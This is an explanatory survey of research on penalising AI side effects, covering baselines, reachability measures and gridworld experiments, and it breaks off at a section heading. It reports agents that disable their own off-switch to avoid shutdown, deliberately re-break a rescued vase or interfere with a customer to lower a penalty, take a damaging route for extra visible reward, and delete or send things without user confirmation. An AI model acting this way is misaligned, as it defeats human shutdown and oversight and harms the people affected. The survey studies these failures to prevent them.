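# Checking an AI system's side effects and its consequences for other agents before it acts

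## What a check before acting has to decide

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to carry out a task, such as steering a robot through a building, tidying the files on a computer or sending email on someone's behalf. In doing so, it can change things that aren't mentioned in its instructions. Researchers call such a change a side effect, and a negative side effect if it leaves someone worse off. Some side effects are irreversible, so researchers try to catch them before the agent acts. Computer scientists have worked on this since at least the 1990s in automated planning, reinforcement learning (where a program learns from numerical rewards), control engineering and, most recently, agents built on language models. Their methods differ a good deal, partly because they define an unwanted change differently.

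### The vase and the omelette

The usual example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because the straight line is quicker and breaking the vase doesn't reduce the reward.

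Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare this task with making an omelette, for which the agent has to break eggs. A broken egg is as irreversible as a broken vase, so a check that looks only for irreversible changes cannot distinguish between them. The difference is that the omelette requires broken eggs, whereas the robot can avoid breaking the vase by taking a little more time to walk round it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna likewise defined a side effect as an impact "that's unnecessary for achieving its objective".

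Products on sale have caused side effects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) mentions a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house, and another in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. It also discusses a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians when it drives through puddles because its model leaves out this effect. If every route has puddles, the car cannot reach its destination without splashing people, and how much splashing to accept depends on what its user will tolerate.

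"Change nothing" is the wrong rule, as the omelette example shows. Krakovna and colleagues considered a constraint that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable. This would forbid making an omelette, however large the reward, because the eggs can't be unbroken. Amodei and colleagues had earlier considered a softer rule, a penalty that grows with the distance between the world's present state and its starting state. But this also penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. The agent loses reward whenever someone rearranges the desks, for example, so it has an incentive to interfere.

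Suppose a check counts only the changes the agent itself causes. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that in a chaotic environment, almost any action eventually leads to a very different world from the one inaction would have produced. Even moving around may alter the weather. A penalty on all such differences either stops the agent from acting at all or, if the designer weakens it enough to permit movement, lets real damage through. The count also depends on how the world is described. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is unchanging under one description and constantly changing under another.

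### A list nobody can finish

An alternative is to list the forbidden changes. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives the example of a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup. The paper proposes two kinds of constraint. A "dont-disturb" constraint names a condition that the agent must never make false, such as that a file has a copy on tape. A "restore" constraint names a condition that should hold again once the agent has finished, such as that the files it unpacked are packed up again. Before the planning program adds an action to its plan, it compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb constraint. If they conflict, the program can still keep the action if the effect was already true at the outset, if it can prevent the effect, or if it can make the effect harmless,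 for instance by backing up the file first. Otherwise it drops the action and searches for another. Dont-disturb constraints take priority over the user's orders, which take priority over restore constraints.

This is a check before acting in the full sense, and it takes little computation. However, it relies on the strong assumptions that the agent knows the whole initial state, can predict every effect exactly and is the only cause of change in its world. It also protects only what somebody thought to list. Amodei and colleagues raised this objection to lists in general. A designer can penalise breaking a vase, but the robot could damage many other things, such as by shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls.

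Both they and Krakovna and colleagues saw a link to the frame problem, which researchers in logic-based AI first described in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules, that painting an object gives it a new colour and that moving it gives it a new position. If a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden, the two rules don't imply that it is still blue, because they leave open the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The designer has to add that moving doesn't change colour and painting doesn't change position, and with M actions and N properties this takes almost M × N extra statements. Logicians have more or less solved this narrow problem by formalising the default assumption that a property stays the same unless there is evidence to the contrary. Philosophers still debate the wider problem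 of how a reasoner could identify the consequences that matter without going through all the others.

An agent needs to know what should stay the same, as well as predict what will. It may foresee that the vase will break and still have no reason to avoid breaking it. Lindner and colleagues split the full reward that a designer has in mind into a part about the task, which is fairly easy to write, and a part about the environment, which would have to cover everything that can go wrong beyond the task. Much of the research therefore replaces the second part with a general measure of change, on the grounds that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a disturbance is more likely to hurt than to help. This is probably true in a furnished office but probably not in a building that has just flooded.

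Designers of language-model agents have recently returned to explicit declarations, in a coarser form. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, label every tool a model can call as pure (it only computes), read, write or destructive (its result can't be undone). Sending an email counts as destructive because people will have read it. In their simulated office, a small open model without the paper's extra training deleted or sent things 94 times without the user's confirmation. Four labels are far easier to write than a list of vases, but someone still has to give each tool the right label.

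### States, actions and values

Most of the methods use the vocabulary of the Markov decision process, which has five parts. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions. A *state* $s$ describes the world at one moment, including where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. An *action* $a$ is something the agent can do in that state. The *transition probabilities* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the chance that taking $a$ in $s$ leads to state $s'$, and they do not depend on anything that happened before $s$. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ is a number the designer assigns to taking $a$ in $s$. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, gives a reward $t$ steps away the weight $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less.

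A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability with which the agent takes each action in each state. The *value function* $V^{\pi}(s)$ of a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. It equals the reward for the next action plus the discounted value of the state to which that action leads, averaged over the actions the policy may take and the states that may follow:

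$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\left[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

A *Q-value* $Q(s,a)$ scores a single action. In the sense that matters here, it is the expected total if the agent takes $a$ now and acts as well as possible from then on:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Q-values let a designer compare taking an action with not taking it. One family of impact penalties is based on this comparison under many reward functions at once, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) expresses it using Q-values.

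Such a comparison needs an action that stands for doing nothing, called the *no-op*. Krakovna and colleagues define it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Much of this research uses gridworlds, simulated worlds of a few squares, where the programmer adds the no-op to the list of moves. Krakovna acknowledged on AXRP that doing nothing is much less well defined in the real world.

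### Penalty, veto and restricted learning

A designer can put a check in three places. One is the reward itself. Krakovna and colleagues write the total that the agent receives at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline, the state with which one compares the actual outcome, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the deviation weighs. Some invented numbers show how this can separate the vase from the eggs. Let the goal be worth 1 and $\gamma$ be 0.9. The straight path reaches the goal on the fourth action, for a discounted reward of $0.9^3 = 0.729$, and the detour reaches it on the sixth, for $0.9^5 \approx 0.590$. The shortcut is worth about 0.139 more. If the vase breaks on the second action and the agent pays the penalty once, at that step, any penalty above roughly 0.154 makes the detour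 the better choice. Now let the omelette also be worth 1 and be ready on the fourth action, with the eggs broken on the first. Cooking still pays as long as the penalty stays below 0.729. A value of $\beta$ that puts both penalties between those limits gets both cases right. Had the omelette been worth only a tenth as much, and the eggs counted for as much as the vase, no such value would exist.

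A related approach sets a limit instead of a penalty. The agent maximises reward while keeping the expected total of some unwanted quantity under that limit. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that many algorithms solve this problem by turning the limit back into a penalty, whose weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is below it.

The check can also sit between the agent and the world, as a veto. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety filter as a function that takes the current state and the proposed action and returns the action to execute. An ideal filter lets safe actions through unchanged and replaces the rest. Amodei and colleagues describe a simple version, in which a fixed routine takes over a robot helicopter when it gets near the ground and spins the propellers to gain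 height. They observe that this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them.

The third place is the learning process. A reinforcement learner improves by trying actions, and common exploration methods either pick actions at random or treat untried ones as promising, regardless of danger. Safe exploration means learning by trial without unacceptable errors. A designer may run the early trials in a simulator, start the agent off with human demonstrations, or allow free exploration only where even the worst action leaves time to recover, as with a quadcopter flying high above the ground.

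Amodei and colleagues listed side effects and safe exploration as separate items among five research problems because they have different causes. A robot breaks a vase because its objective is wrong, but it pushes a wet mop into an electrical outlet because it has not yet learned what will happen. Lindner and colleagues distinguish such cases by asking whether the damage would still occur if an oracle gave the robot the best possible policy for its reward. The robot would still break the vase, but it would keep the mop out of the outlet. Saisubramanian and colleagues use "side effect" more broadly, to include damage caused by gaps in the agent's knowledge. For example, self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls that would not move, because the cars were not programmed to edge forward and startle the birds, and perfecting the reward would not have fixed this.

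Of the three approaches, only a veto by its nature inspects each action just before it happens. A penalty applies during training, and the trained agent then follows its policy without a check on each action, even in situations unlike any it trained on. An agent that plans afresh at every step is a partial exception, since it can work out the penalty for each candidate action before choosing, but a large enough reward will still outweigh the penalty for any amount of damage. Some restrictions on learning check each action and others don't. A filter can vet every trial, as it does in the scheme of Oh and colleagues, who use the same filter in training and deployment, whereas a simulator vets nothing and only limits the harm mistakes do. Oh and colleagues warn that a limit on expected harm can still permit a rare catastrophe if the average stays under the limit. A veto doesn't average harm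 in this way, but it depends on someone having defined failure correctly.

### What to ask of a method

Every check has to define what counts as impact. It may count states the agent can no longer reach, rewards it can no longer earn, entry into a region that a designer has marked as failure, or a call to a tool labelled "destructive". The term has also widened. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), a set of tests for current AI models, lists unauthorised access, privacy breaches and excessive use of resources under negative side effects, along with irreversible changes to a system. A measure that only detects broken objects would miss an agent reading a private file.

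The check also has to measure impact against a baseline. Depending on the baseline, a penalty on impact can protect the vase or give the agent a reason to break it.

Methods also differ in what they need in advance. Some need the exact transition probabilities, which are available for a gridworld but not for an office. Others need a list of failure states, a person who answers questions, or a trustworthy label on every tool. A guarantee is only as reliable as this input, so an engineer may learn less from a proof about a small known world than from a modest success rate measured in a large unknown one.

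Finally, a method has to decide how to treat other agents, even if it ignores them. Amodei and colleagues argued that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding harm to others' interests, so an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes. The ordinary decision process doesn't represent those interests. It contains one agent and models everyone else only through the transition probabilities, as it does the weather. This works poorly when the others adapt to what the agent does, because the probabilities then change. It also misses damage that no single agent causes. For example, two delivery robots could block both of a building's exits by parking in front of one each, but a check that examines either robot alone would find that people can still get out.

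## Compared with what: the choice of baseline

Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the task reward, and the designer can choose the penalty's deviation measure $d$ and its baseline state $s'$ separately. The baseline determines which changes the agent is penalised for, and the deviation measure determines how much each change is penalised.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had already written the trade-off as $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ is success at the task and $R$ is impact. They put an upper bound on $u$ but none on $R$, so that a powerful system's success at the task can't outweigh an enormous impact. The formula doesn't specify which world to compare the actual one with.

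### The starting state

The simplest baseline is the state in which the agent began, so $s'_t = s_0$ at every step. This requires no predictions, and it works well if only the agent changes the world. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) point out in *Conservative Agency* that otherwise the agent can be penalized for changes it had no part in, such as the movement of a clock's hands.

Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld to show the consequence. A conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish forward one square after each of the agent's actions, and a customer eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can go there directly or through the dish's square, which pushes the dish off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps.

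They trained their agents with tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated Q-value for every action in every state. Each run lasted 10,000 episodes, with random exploration falling to zero over the first 9,000. They scaled the results so that 1 stood for the desired behaviour and 0 for the bad behaviour, and averaged them over 20 random seeds. For each penalty they tried eight values of $\beta$ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the best one, so a score of 0 means none of the eight worked.

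An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it had no reason to touch the sushi and usually didn't. With the starting-state baseline, the score fell to 0 for two of the three deviation measures, relative reachability and attainable utility. Relative reachability averages how much harder it has become to reach each possible state, and attainable utility averages the change in what the agent could earn under other reward functions. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state with sushi in it, so it incurs a penalty. The agent can avoid this penalty by interfering and taking the customer's food away.

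The third measure, unreachability, depends only on how hard it is to return to the baseline state, and it didn't cause interference. However, the agent can't return to the starting state of this world whatever it does, so the penalty stayed at its maximum and didn't affect the agent's choices. Krakovna acknowledged on AXRP that this was an artefact of the gridworld, so the lack of interference is not evidence that the measure is safe.

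A formal definition of interference came later, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. Set the task reward to zero, so that only the reward or penalty for side effects remains, and let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the discounted total that a policy $\pi$ then collects from the start. Let $\pi'$ be the baseline policy, such as always taking the no-op. There is an incentive to interfere if some policy $\pi$ has

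$$W_{\pi}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

Under this definition, an agent without a task should have nothing to gain by acting. Krakovna conceded on AXRP that the definition is incomplete. It specifies which policy should rank first when there is no task, but not how the penalty should rank the others, and that ranking matters once the agent has a task.

### The world had the agent never acted

The inaction baseline, $s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$, is the state the world would be in at time $t$ if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would eat the sushi in that case too, so the agent isn't penalized for letting it happen. In the sushi environment, every penalty with this baseline scored close to 1.

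Armstrong and Levinstein define inaction more strictly, as a world in which nobody ever succeeds in switching the system on. To give such a world a probability, they imagine that the starting signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. The penalty measures how much the likely futures differ depending on whether the signal gets through. This baseline differs slightly from a robot that is switched on and stands still, since people may react to the robot. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest sealing the system in a box where nobody can see whether it is running. It can then make a visible difference only through its decisions. The gridworld experiments use a simpler baseline, a policy that always takes the no-op.

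The inaction baseline has its own fault, because it can keep penalizing an agent for completing its task. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this by putting a vase on the belt, where it breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off and should then leave it alone for the rest of the 20-step episode. But the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the actual world differs from the baseline after the rescue, and the agent is penalized for the difference at every remaining step.

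Even a very small penalty can affect what the agent does. Suppose the agent would need three steps to reach the baseline state, and reachability shrinks by a factor of 0.99 per step. The unreachability penalty at each step is then $\beta(1 - 0.99^3) \approx 0.03\beta$. This is small compared with 50 points, but the agent keeps the 50 points it already has whatever it does next. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break, which is called offsetting.

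With the inaction baseline, unreachability and relative reachability both scored 0 when they accounted for the time needed to reach a state, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. Versions that ignored this time and counted only losses avoided offsetting. They did not penalize the rescue, because the agent could always put the vase back on the belt, so there was nothing to offset. Versions that counted gains as well as losses all led to offsetting. The starting-state baseline did well here because the vase was whole at the start.

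Turner and colleagues found the same two faults in agents that planned several steps ahead with a perfect model of their world, so the faults were not specific to Q-learning. Among the agents using attainable utility, the one with the inaction baseline put a rescued vase back on the belt. The one with the starting-state baseline left the vase alone but, in another world, blocked a pallet moving towards a worker.

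Part of the problem in the vase world is that the task reward is given for removing the vase, not for the vase being whole. Krakovna recalled on AXRP that in the first version, the agent kept moving the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward again. The fix was to arrange the squares so that the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back. By 2021, Krakovna was less enthusiastic about this test.

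### One step at a time

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, $s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$, to remove the incentive to offset. This baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had acted as it did through the previous step and then taken a no-op. Once the vase is off the belt, the next baseline also has it off the belt. The agent is therefore penalized for the rescue only once, in the step when it collects the reward, and gains nothing by reversing it. Every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues combined with this baseline did well in both conveyor-belt worlds.

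However, a baseline that moves forward at every step misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt, where it will break two steps later. Straight after the action, the vase is whole in both the actual state and the baseline, so there is little to penalise. When the vase breaks, a no-op on the latest step would not have saved it, so the baseline also contains a broken vase and the agent is never penalised for breaking it.

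The remedy is to compare futures instead of present states. An inaction rollout is a simulated future in which the agent takes only no-ops. For the vase, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Start from the actual state, with the vase on the belt, and simulate no-ops. The vase is whole after one step, broken after two and broken from then on.
2. Start from the baseline state, in which the agent never picked the vase up, and simulate no-ops. The vase stays whole.
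3. Compare the two futures at each step, give later steps less weight, and charge the result to the action that put the vase on the belt.

If $d_k$ is the deviation between the two futures $k$ steps ahead, the charge is the weighted average

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k d_k$$

Krakovna and colleagues use this for unreachability. For their other measures, they first average the values along each rollout and then compare the averages. As a simplified example, let $d_k$ be 0 while the vase is whole in both futures and 1 once it is broken in only one. Then $d_0 = d_1 = 0$, every later $d_k$ is 1, and the sum is $\gamma^2$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the penalty for putting the vase on the belt is 0.81, whereas comparing present states would give a penalty of 0.

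Turner and colleagues compare the rollouts at a single later moment, which is simpler but misses anything that happens afterwards. Their example shows how much a rollout can matter. An agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the penalty uses one auxiliary reward function, which gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on. Without a rollout, disabling the switch on the first step has a penalty of only 1, because after a single no-op the agent could still disable it on the second. With a rollout, the comparison is with a future in which the agent is shut down, so the penalty is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at the $\gamma$ of 0.996 used in their experiments. In those experiments, the version without rollouts disabled the switch at the default settings.

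Rollouts require a model that predicts what happens if the agent does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model and calculated the rollouts in a way that assumed no chance events, and the good results for stepwise inaction depend on both.

### An open door and a winding road

Rollouts don't prevent every delayed effect. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in 2020 with an agent that has to go to a shop. It must open the front door to leave the house, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. When the agent opens the door, the rollout correctly predicts the broken vase, and the agent receives a penalty. But the rollout assumes that the agent does nothing more, so the penalty is the same whether or not the agent goes on to close the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty,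 while closing it takes an extra step.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives a more alarming version. A car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and after that a no-op keeps it moving at the same speed. The light ahead is red, and a pedestrian is crossing. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, and braking later doesn't undo the penalty. From then on, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, and the penalty may even count stopping as an impact.

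Offsetting isn't always a fault, because an agent sometimes ought to undo something it has done. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish effects that are the purpose of the task from effects that are only a means to it. If the task was to rescue a vase, the agent should not undo the rescue, but it should close a door that it opened only to get out. Stepwise inaction removes the incentive to offset in either case.

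The other weakness comes from the no-op. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. The agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Almost any driving looks harmless compared with a crash. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better default, but admit that such a default is hard to define without reference to the particular task.

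The same problem affects the rollout that starts from the agent's own action. Lindner and colleagues observe that an agent can consider jumping but can't plan its landing, because the rollout forbids any action after the jump. They recommend a different policy for this rollout, such as the one the agent is following. This seems right for the jump, and it would also give the agent credit for a plan to close the door. But the penalty would then depend on a policy that is still changing during training.

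### Proposed replacements

To handle the door example, Krakovna and colleagues returned to the baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start. In that baseline, the door is shut and the vase is whole, so the agent has a reason to close the door. To prevent undesirable offsetting, they would change the task reward so that the agent receives it at every step where the task remains accomplished, such as every step with the vase intact.

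The experiments support only part of this proposal. Agents received an extra reward for remaining able to do possible future tasks. The agent took the sushi off the belt in every episode without a baseline, but never with the inaction baseline. Other runs used a neural network to estimate the extra reward, which is less exact but can handle larger worlds. In those runs, the baseline reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. The experiments included neither the door nor the vase on the belt, so they did not test whether the new task reward prevents bad offsetting.

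Lindner and colleagues object to the new task reward for three reasons. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it ignore side effects of the finished state. Many tasks have no finished state and give reward along the way. And an agent that is rewarded for as long as the task stays done has a reason to resist being switched off. Daniel Filan, the interviewer on AXRP, also argued that the purpose of a cure for cancer is everything people do with the years they gain, and no designer can write all of that into a reward. Krakovna agreed that this was hard.

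The inaction baseline also becomes less relevant with time. After a year of work, the agent would be comparing the world with one in which it had done nothing all year. Krakovna therefore considered restarting the baseline whenever the agent completes a subtask, but called this ad hoc. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) discuss a similar compromise, in which the agent plans a fixed number of steps and compares the whole plan with doing nothing over the same period. The agent would then have a reason to close the door on its way out, but no reason to reverse changes it made long ago, which people may since have come to rely on. It could still miss harm that appears only after the period ends.

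A different proposal from Lindner and colleagues uses a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would be allowed to undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. This matches the distinction between the vase and the door more closely than a time limit does. However, it needs a causal graph of the environment, and so far it applies only to tasks with a definite goal state.

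In the discussion below Vika's post, a commenter suggested comparing each outcome with the present state. Alexander Turner replied that this would give the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown, because being switched off is a large change from being on. Turner proposed training a simpler policy to represent what normally happens and using it in place of the no-op. On a winding road, this policy might act like an ordinary driver who stays in the lane. Someone would still have to choose what to train that policy on.

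Researchers also disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues think it should represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues think it should represent only what happens by default, which may be bad, in order to leave out harm the agent didn't cause. The winding road example supports using a safe policy, at least for stepwise inaction, because a no-op endangers the car only as a result of the agent's earlier driving. If the agent started in a parked car, the inaction baseline avoids the problem, because the car never sets off and the coffee stays in its cup. But if the agent took over from a human at full speed, doing nothing from the start also ends in a crash.

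### Other people in the baseline

Every inaction baseline includes a forecast of what other agents will do. The sushi experiment worked because the programmers had written the customer's behaviour into the simulation. In a real restaurant, the robot would have to predict whether a particular customer will eat a dish. If it wrongly predicts that the customer won't eat it, the penalty gives the robot the same reason to interfere as the starting-state baseline did.

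Turner and colleagues describe the baselines as different assumptions about how the world comes to suit people. With the starting state as the baseline, the assumption is that people have already arranged things as they want them. With the inaction baseline, it is that they will do so if the agent does nothing. With stepwise inaction, it is that they keep rearranging things in response to the agent, so their latest adjustments count as part of the default.

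People would respond to inaction as well. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that if their system failed to start, its owners would probably try again. The baseline world, which is meant to exclude the system, would then soon contain it, and the penalty would not count any effects common to both worlds. They suggest possible ways to exclude these later attempts but don't work them out. A household robot has a milder form of this problem. If it stood still all morning, someone else would probably do the shopping, so the baseline has to include that trip and whatever the person does with the front door.

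Uncertainty about people makes the comparison harder still. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who has a 10 per cent chance of knocking over a vase when they walk into a room. Averaging over the possible outcomes gives a baseline in which the vase is 90 per cent intact. If the penalty equals any shortfall from that figure, an agent that does nothing receives a penalty of 0.9 in a tenth of cases, or 0.09 on average. It can avoid this by stopping the person, so averaging brings back the incentive to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues would instead compare each outcome with what this person was going to do on this occasion. In a simulation, a programmer can find this out by running the same random seed again without the agent's actions, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do this outside a simulation.

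The forecast becomes circular when the other agents are machines with penalties of their own. Suppose two warehouse robots share an aisle. The first needs to predict what the second would do if the first stood still, but the second's choice may depend on a similar forecast about the first. Someone has to hold one robot's policy fixed before the other can calculate its baseline. Even if both robots forecast correctly, they can miss damage that only their combined actions cause.

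## Impact as lost reachability

After choosing a baseline, a designer still has to measure how far the actual state is from it to calculate the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues do this by counting lost options. If the agent breaks a vase, it can no longer reach any state in which that vase is whole. This loss counts even if nobody listed vases in advance.

They write $R(x;y)$ for the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. It is the chance of getting from $x$ to $y$ under the best policy, discounted for the time the trip takes:

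$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor that applies only to reachability. If the agent never arrives, $N_\pi$ is infinite and the term is zero. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state that the best policy always reaches in three steps has a reachability of about 0.97. If the best policy reaches it in three steps half the time and otherwise never does, its reachability is about 0.485.

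The values can be worked out recursively. Every state reaches itself, so $R(y;y) = 1$, and for any other $x$

$$R(x;y) = \gamma_r \max_{a} \sum_{z} P(z \mid x,a)\, R(z;y)$$

When $\gamma_r = 1$, how long the trip takes doesn't affect $R(x;y)$, which is then the probability that the agent can ever get from $x$ to $y$. In a world without chance events, this probability is either 0 or 1.

### One vase or a hundred

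The simplest measure to build from this is unreachability, which depends only on how hard it is to get from the current state $s_t$ to the baseline state $s'_t$:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

Without discounting, unreachability penalises only changes that the agent might be unable to undo. With discounting, it also charges a little for reversible ones.

A single irreversible change is enough to raise the penalty to its maximum of 1. Suppose every vase is whole in the baseline. After the agent breaks one, it can never get back to the baseline, so $R$ is 0 and the penalty is 1. If it breaks ninety-nine more, the penalty is still 1. An agent whose task requires one irreversible change therefore has no reason to avoid others. Krakovna and colleagues observe in their 2020 paper that the penalty would be the same for breaking an egg as for setting the kitchen on fire.

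Relative reachability looks at every state instead of just the baseline. For each state $s$, it asks how much harder $s$ is to reach from where the agent is than it would be from the baseline, and it averages the losses over the whole set of states $\mathcal{S}$:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{\sum_{s} L(s)}{|\mathcal{S}|}, \qquad L(s) = \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Here $L(s)$ is the loss for state $s$. Because of the maximum with zero, states that have become easier to reach don't cancel out the losses.

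To see how this behaves, take a room with $n$ vases, ignore where the agent is standing and set $\gamma_r = 1$. Each vase is either whole or broken for good, so the room has $2^n$ possible states. In the baseline every vase is whole and all $2^n$ states are reachable, since the agent could break any selection of them. Once $k$ vases are broken, only the $2^{n-k}$ states in which those $k$ are broken remain. The penalty is the fraction that has gone:

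$$\frac{2^n - 2^{n-k}}{2^n} = 1 - 2^{-k}$$

One broken vase costs 0.5, two cost 0.75 and ten cost about 0.999. The total number of vases drops out.

So the measure does distinguish breaking one vase from breaking a hundred, but not by much. The first vase adds more to the penalty than the other ninety-nine together, and the tenth adds only about 0.001. Raising $\beta$, the weight on the penalty, doesn't fix this. To protect a tenth vase from a shortcut worth 0.01 points, $\beta$ would have to be a little over 10. The first vase would then add about 5 points to the penalty, which might stop the agent from doing any task that involves breaking something. Using the stepwise baseline doesn't change these increments, because each new breakage still makes the same number of states unreachable.

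### Weighting the states

Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight $w_s$ in the sum, because people value some states far more than others, and learning the weights from human feedback. This could make an heirloom count for more than a jam jar. Whether it helps with the tenth vase depends on which states get the most weight. Asked which state of the room they value most, people will probably choose the one with every vase whole. But if that state gets all the weight and is also the baseline, the formula reduces to unreachability, and breaking a second vase adds no penalty.

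The penalty is proportional to the number of vases broken if each of the $n$ states in which exactly one vase is whole has weight $1/n$ and every other state has weight zero. Each of these $n$ states stays reachable as long as its one vase survives, so breaking $k$ vases gives a penalty of $k/n$. However, nobody would pick out a room with one whole vase and the rest broken as something to preserve, so a designer couldn't expect to learn these weights by asking people what they like.

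Krakovna mentioned on AXRP that one could instead measure the reachability of sets of states. If there is one set for each vase, containing all the states in which that vase is whole, the average loss is again $k/n$ and the weights look natural. But somebody has to specify which sets matter, which is close to writing the list of vases that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

The result also depends on how finely the designer describes the room. If the description records which of nine places an intact vase stands in, the vase has ten possible conditions including "broken", and breaking it makes nine tenths of the states unreachable instead of half.

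### The box in the corner

The standard test for these measures comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017), a set of small environments for safety problems. An agent has to reach a goal square, and a box is in the way. If the agent walks into the box, the box moves one square further, provided that square is free. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays forever. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes it to the right, where it can still push it back.

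The agent receives 50 points at the goal and loses one point per step. A separate performance score, which the agent never sees, deducts a further 5 points if the box ends up against a continuous wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the test for agents built on language models, reports that the corner route earns 45 visible points but has a performance score of 35. The safe route scores 43 on both, so the agent takes the damaging corner route to gain two visible points.

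Krakovna and colleagues ran their Q-learning agents in this world with each measure and each baseline, on a scale where 1 means the safe route and 0 the corner. The agent without a penalty scored 0. Unreachability also scored 0, whichever baseline they used. Relative reachability came close to 1 with all of them, as did attainable utility. (Nothing in this world moves by itself, so the starting-state and inaction baselines are the same here.)

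Unreachability fails because the agent can't restore the starting state after either push. It can push the box back from the right, but it then ends up on the other side of the box. Both pushes get a penalty of 1, so the agent takes the shorter route. Krakovna argued on AXRP that this failure reflects a real problem, because irreversibility comes in degrees. A box beside a wall can still move in some directions, but a box in a corner can't move at all. Relative reachability gives the corner a larger penalty because it rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else.

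The success is less impressive because the researchers tuned $\beta$ using the performance score, which is hidden from the agent. A designer has no such score outside a test.

### Options the agent keeps for itself

The formula counts only losses in what the agent can reach, so it doesn't penalise the agent for gaining options, a kind of impact that many people would worry about more than vases. Krakovna and colleagues also tested their measures in a world where the agent can disable its own off-switch. With the inaction baseline, an agent using the loss-only version of relative reachability disabled the switch. In that baseline the agent gets shut down and can reach very little, so staying on only adds options, which the formula ignores. When the measure counted gains as well as losses, the agent left the switch alone. But that version also penalises the agent for opening up possibilities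 that people want, such as clearing a blocked road.

Naiff and Goel object more generally that an agent with enough power can change the world a great deal and still keep its own options open, because it has so many actions to choose from. A robot that locks a storeroom and keeps the key loses no reachability, even though nobody else in the building can now get in. The measure works best when the agent loses the same options as other people, as when a vase breaks and nobody can use it.

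### The cost of comparing every pair of states

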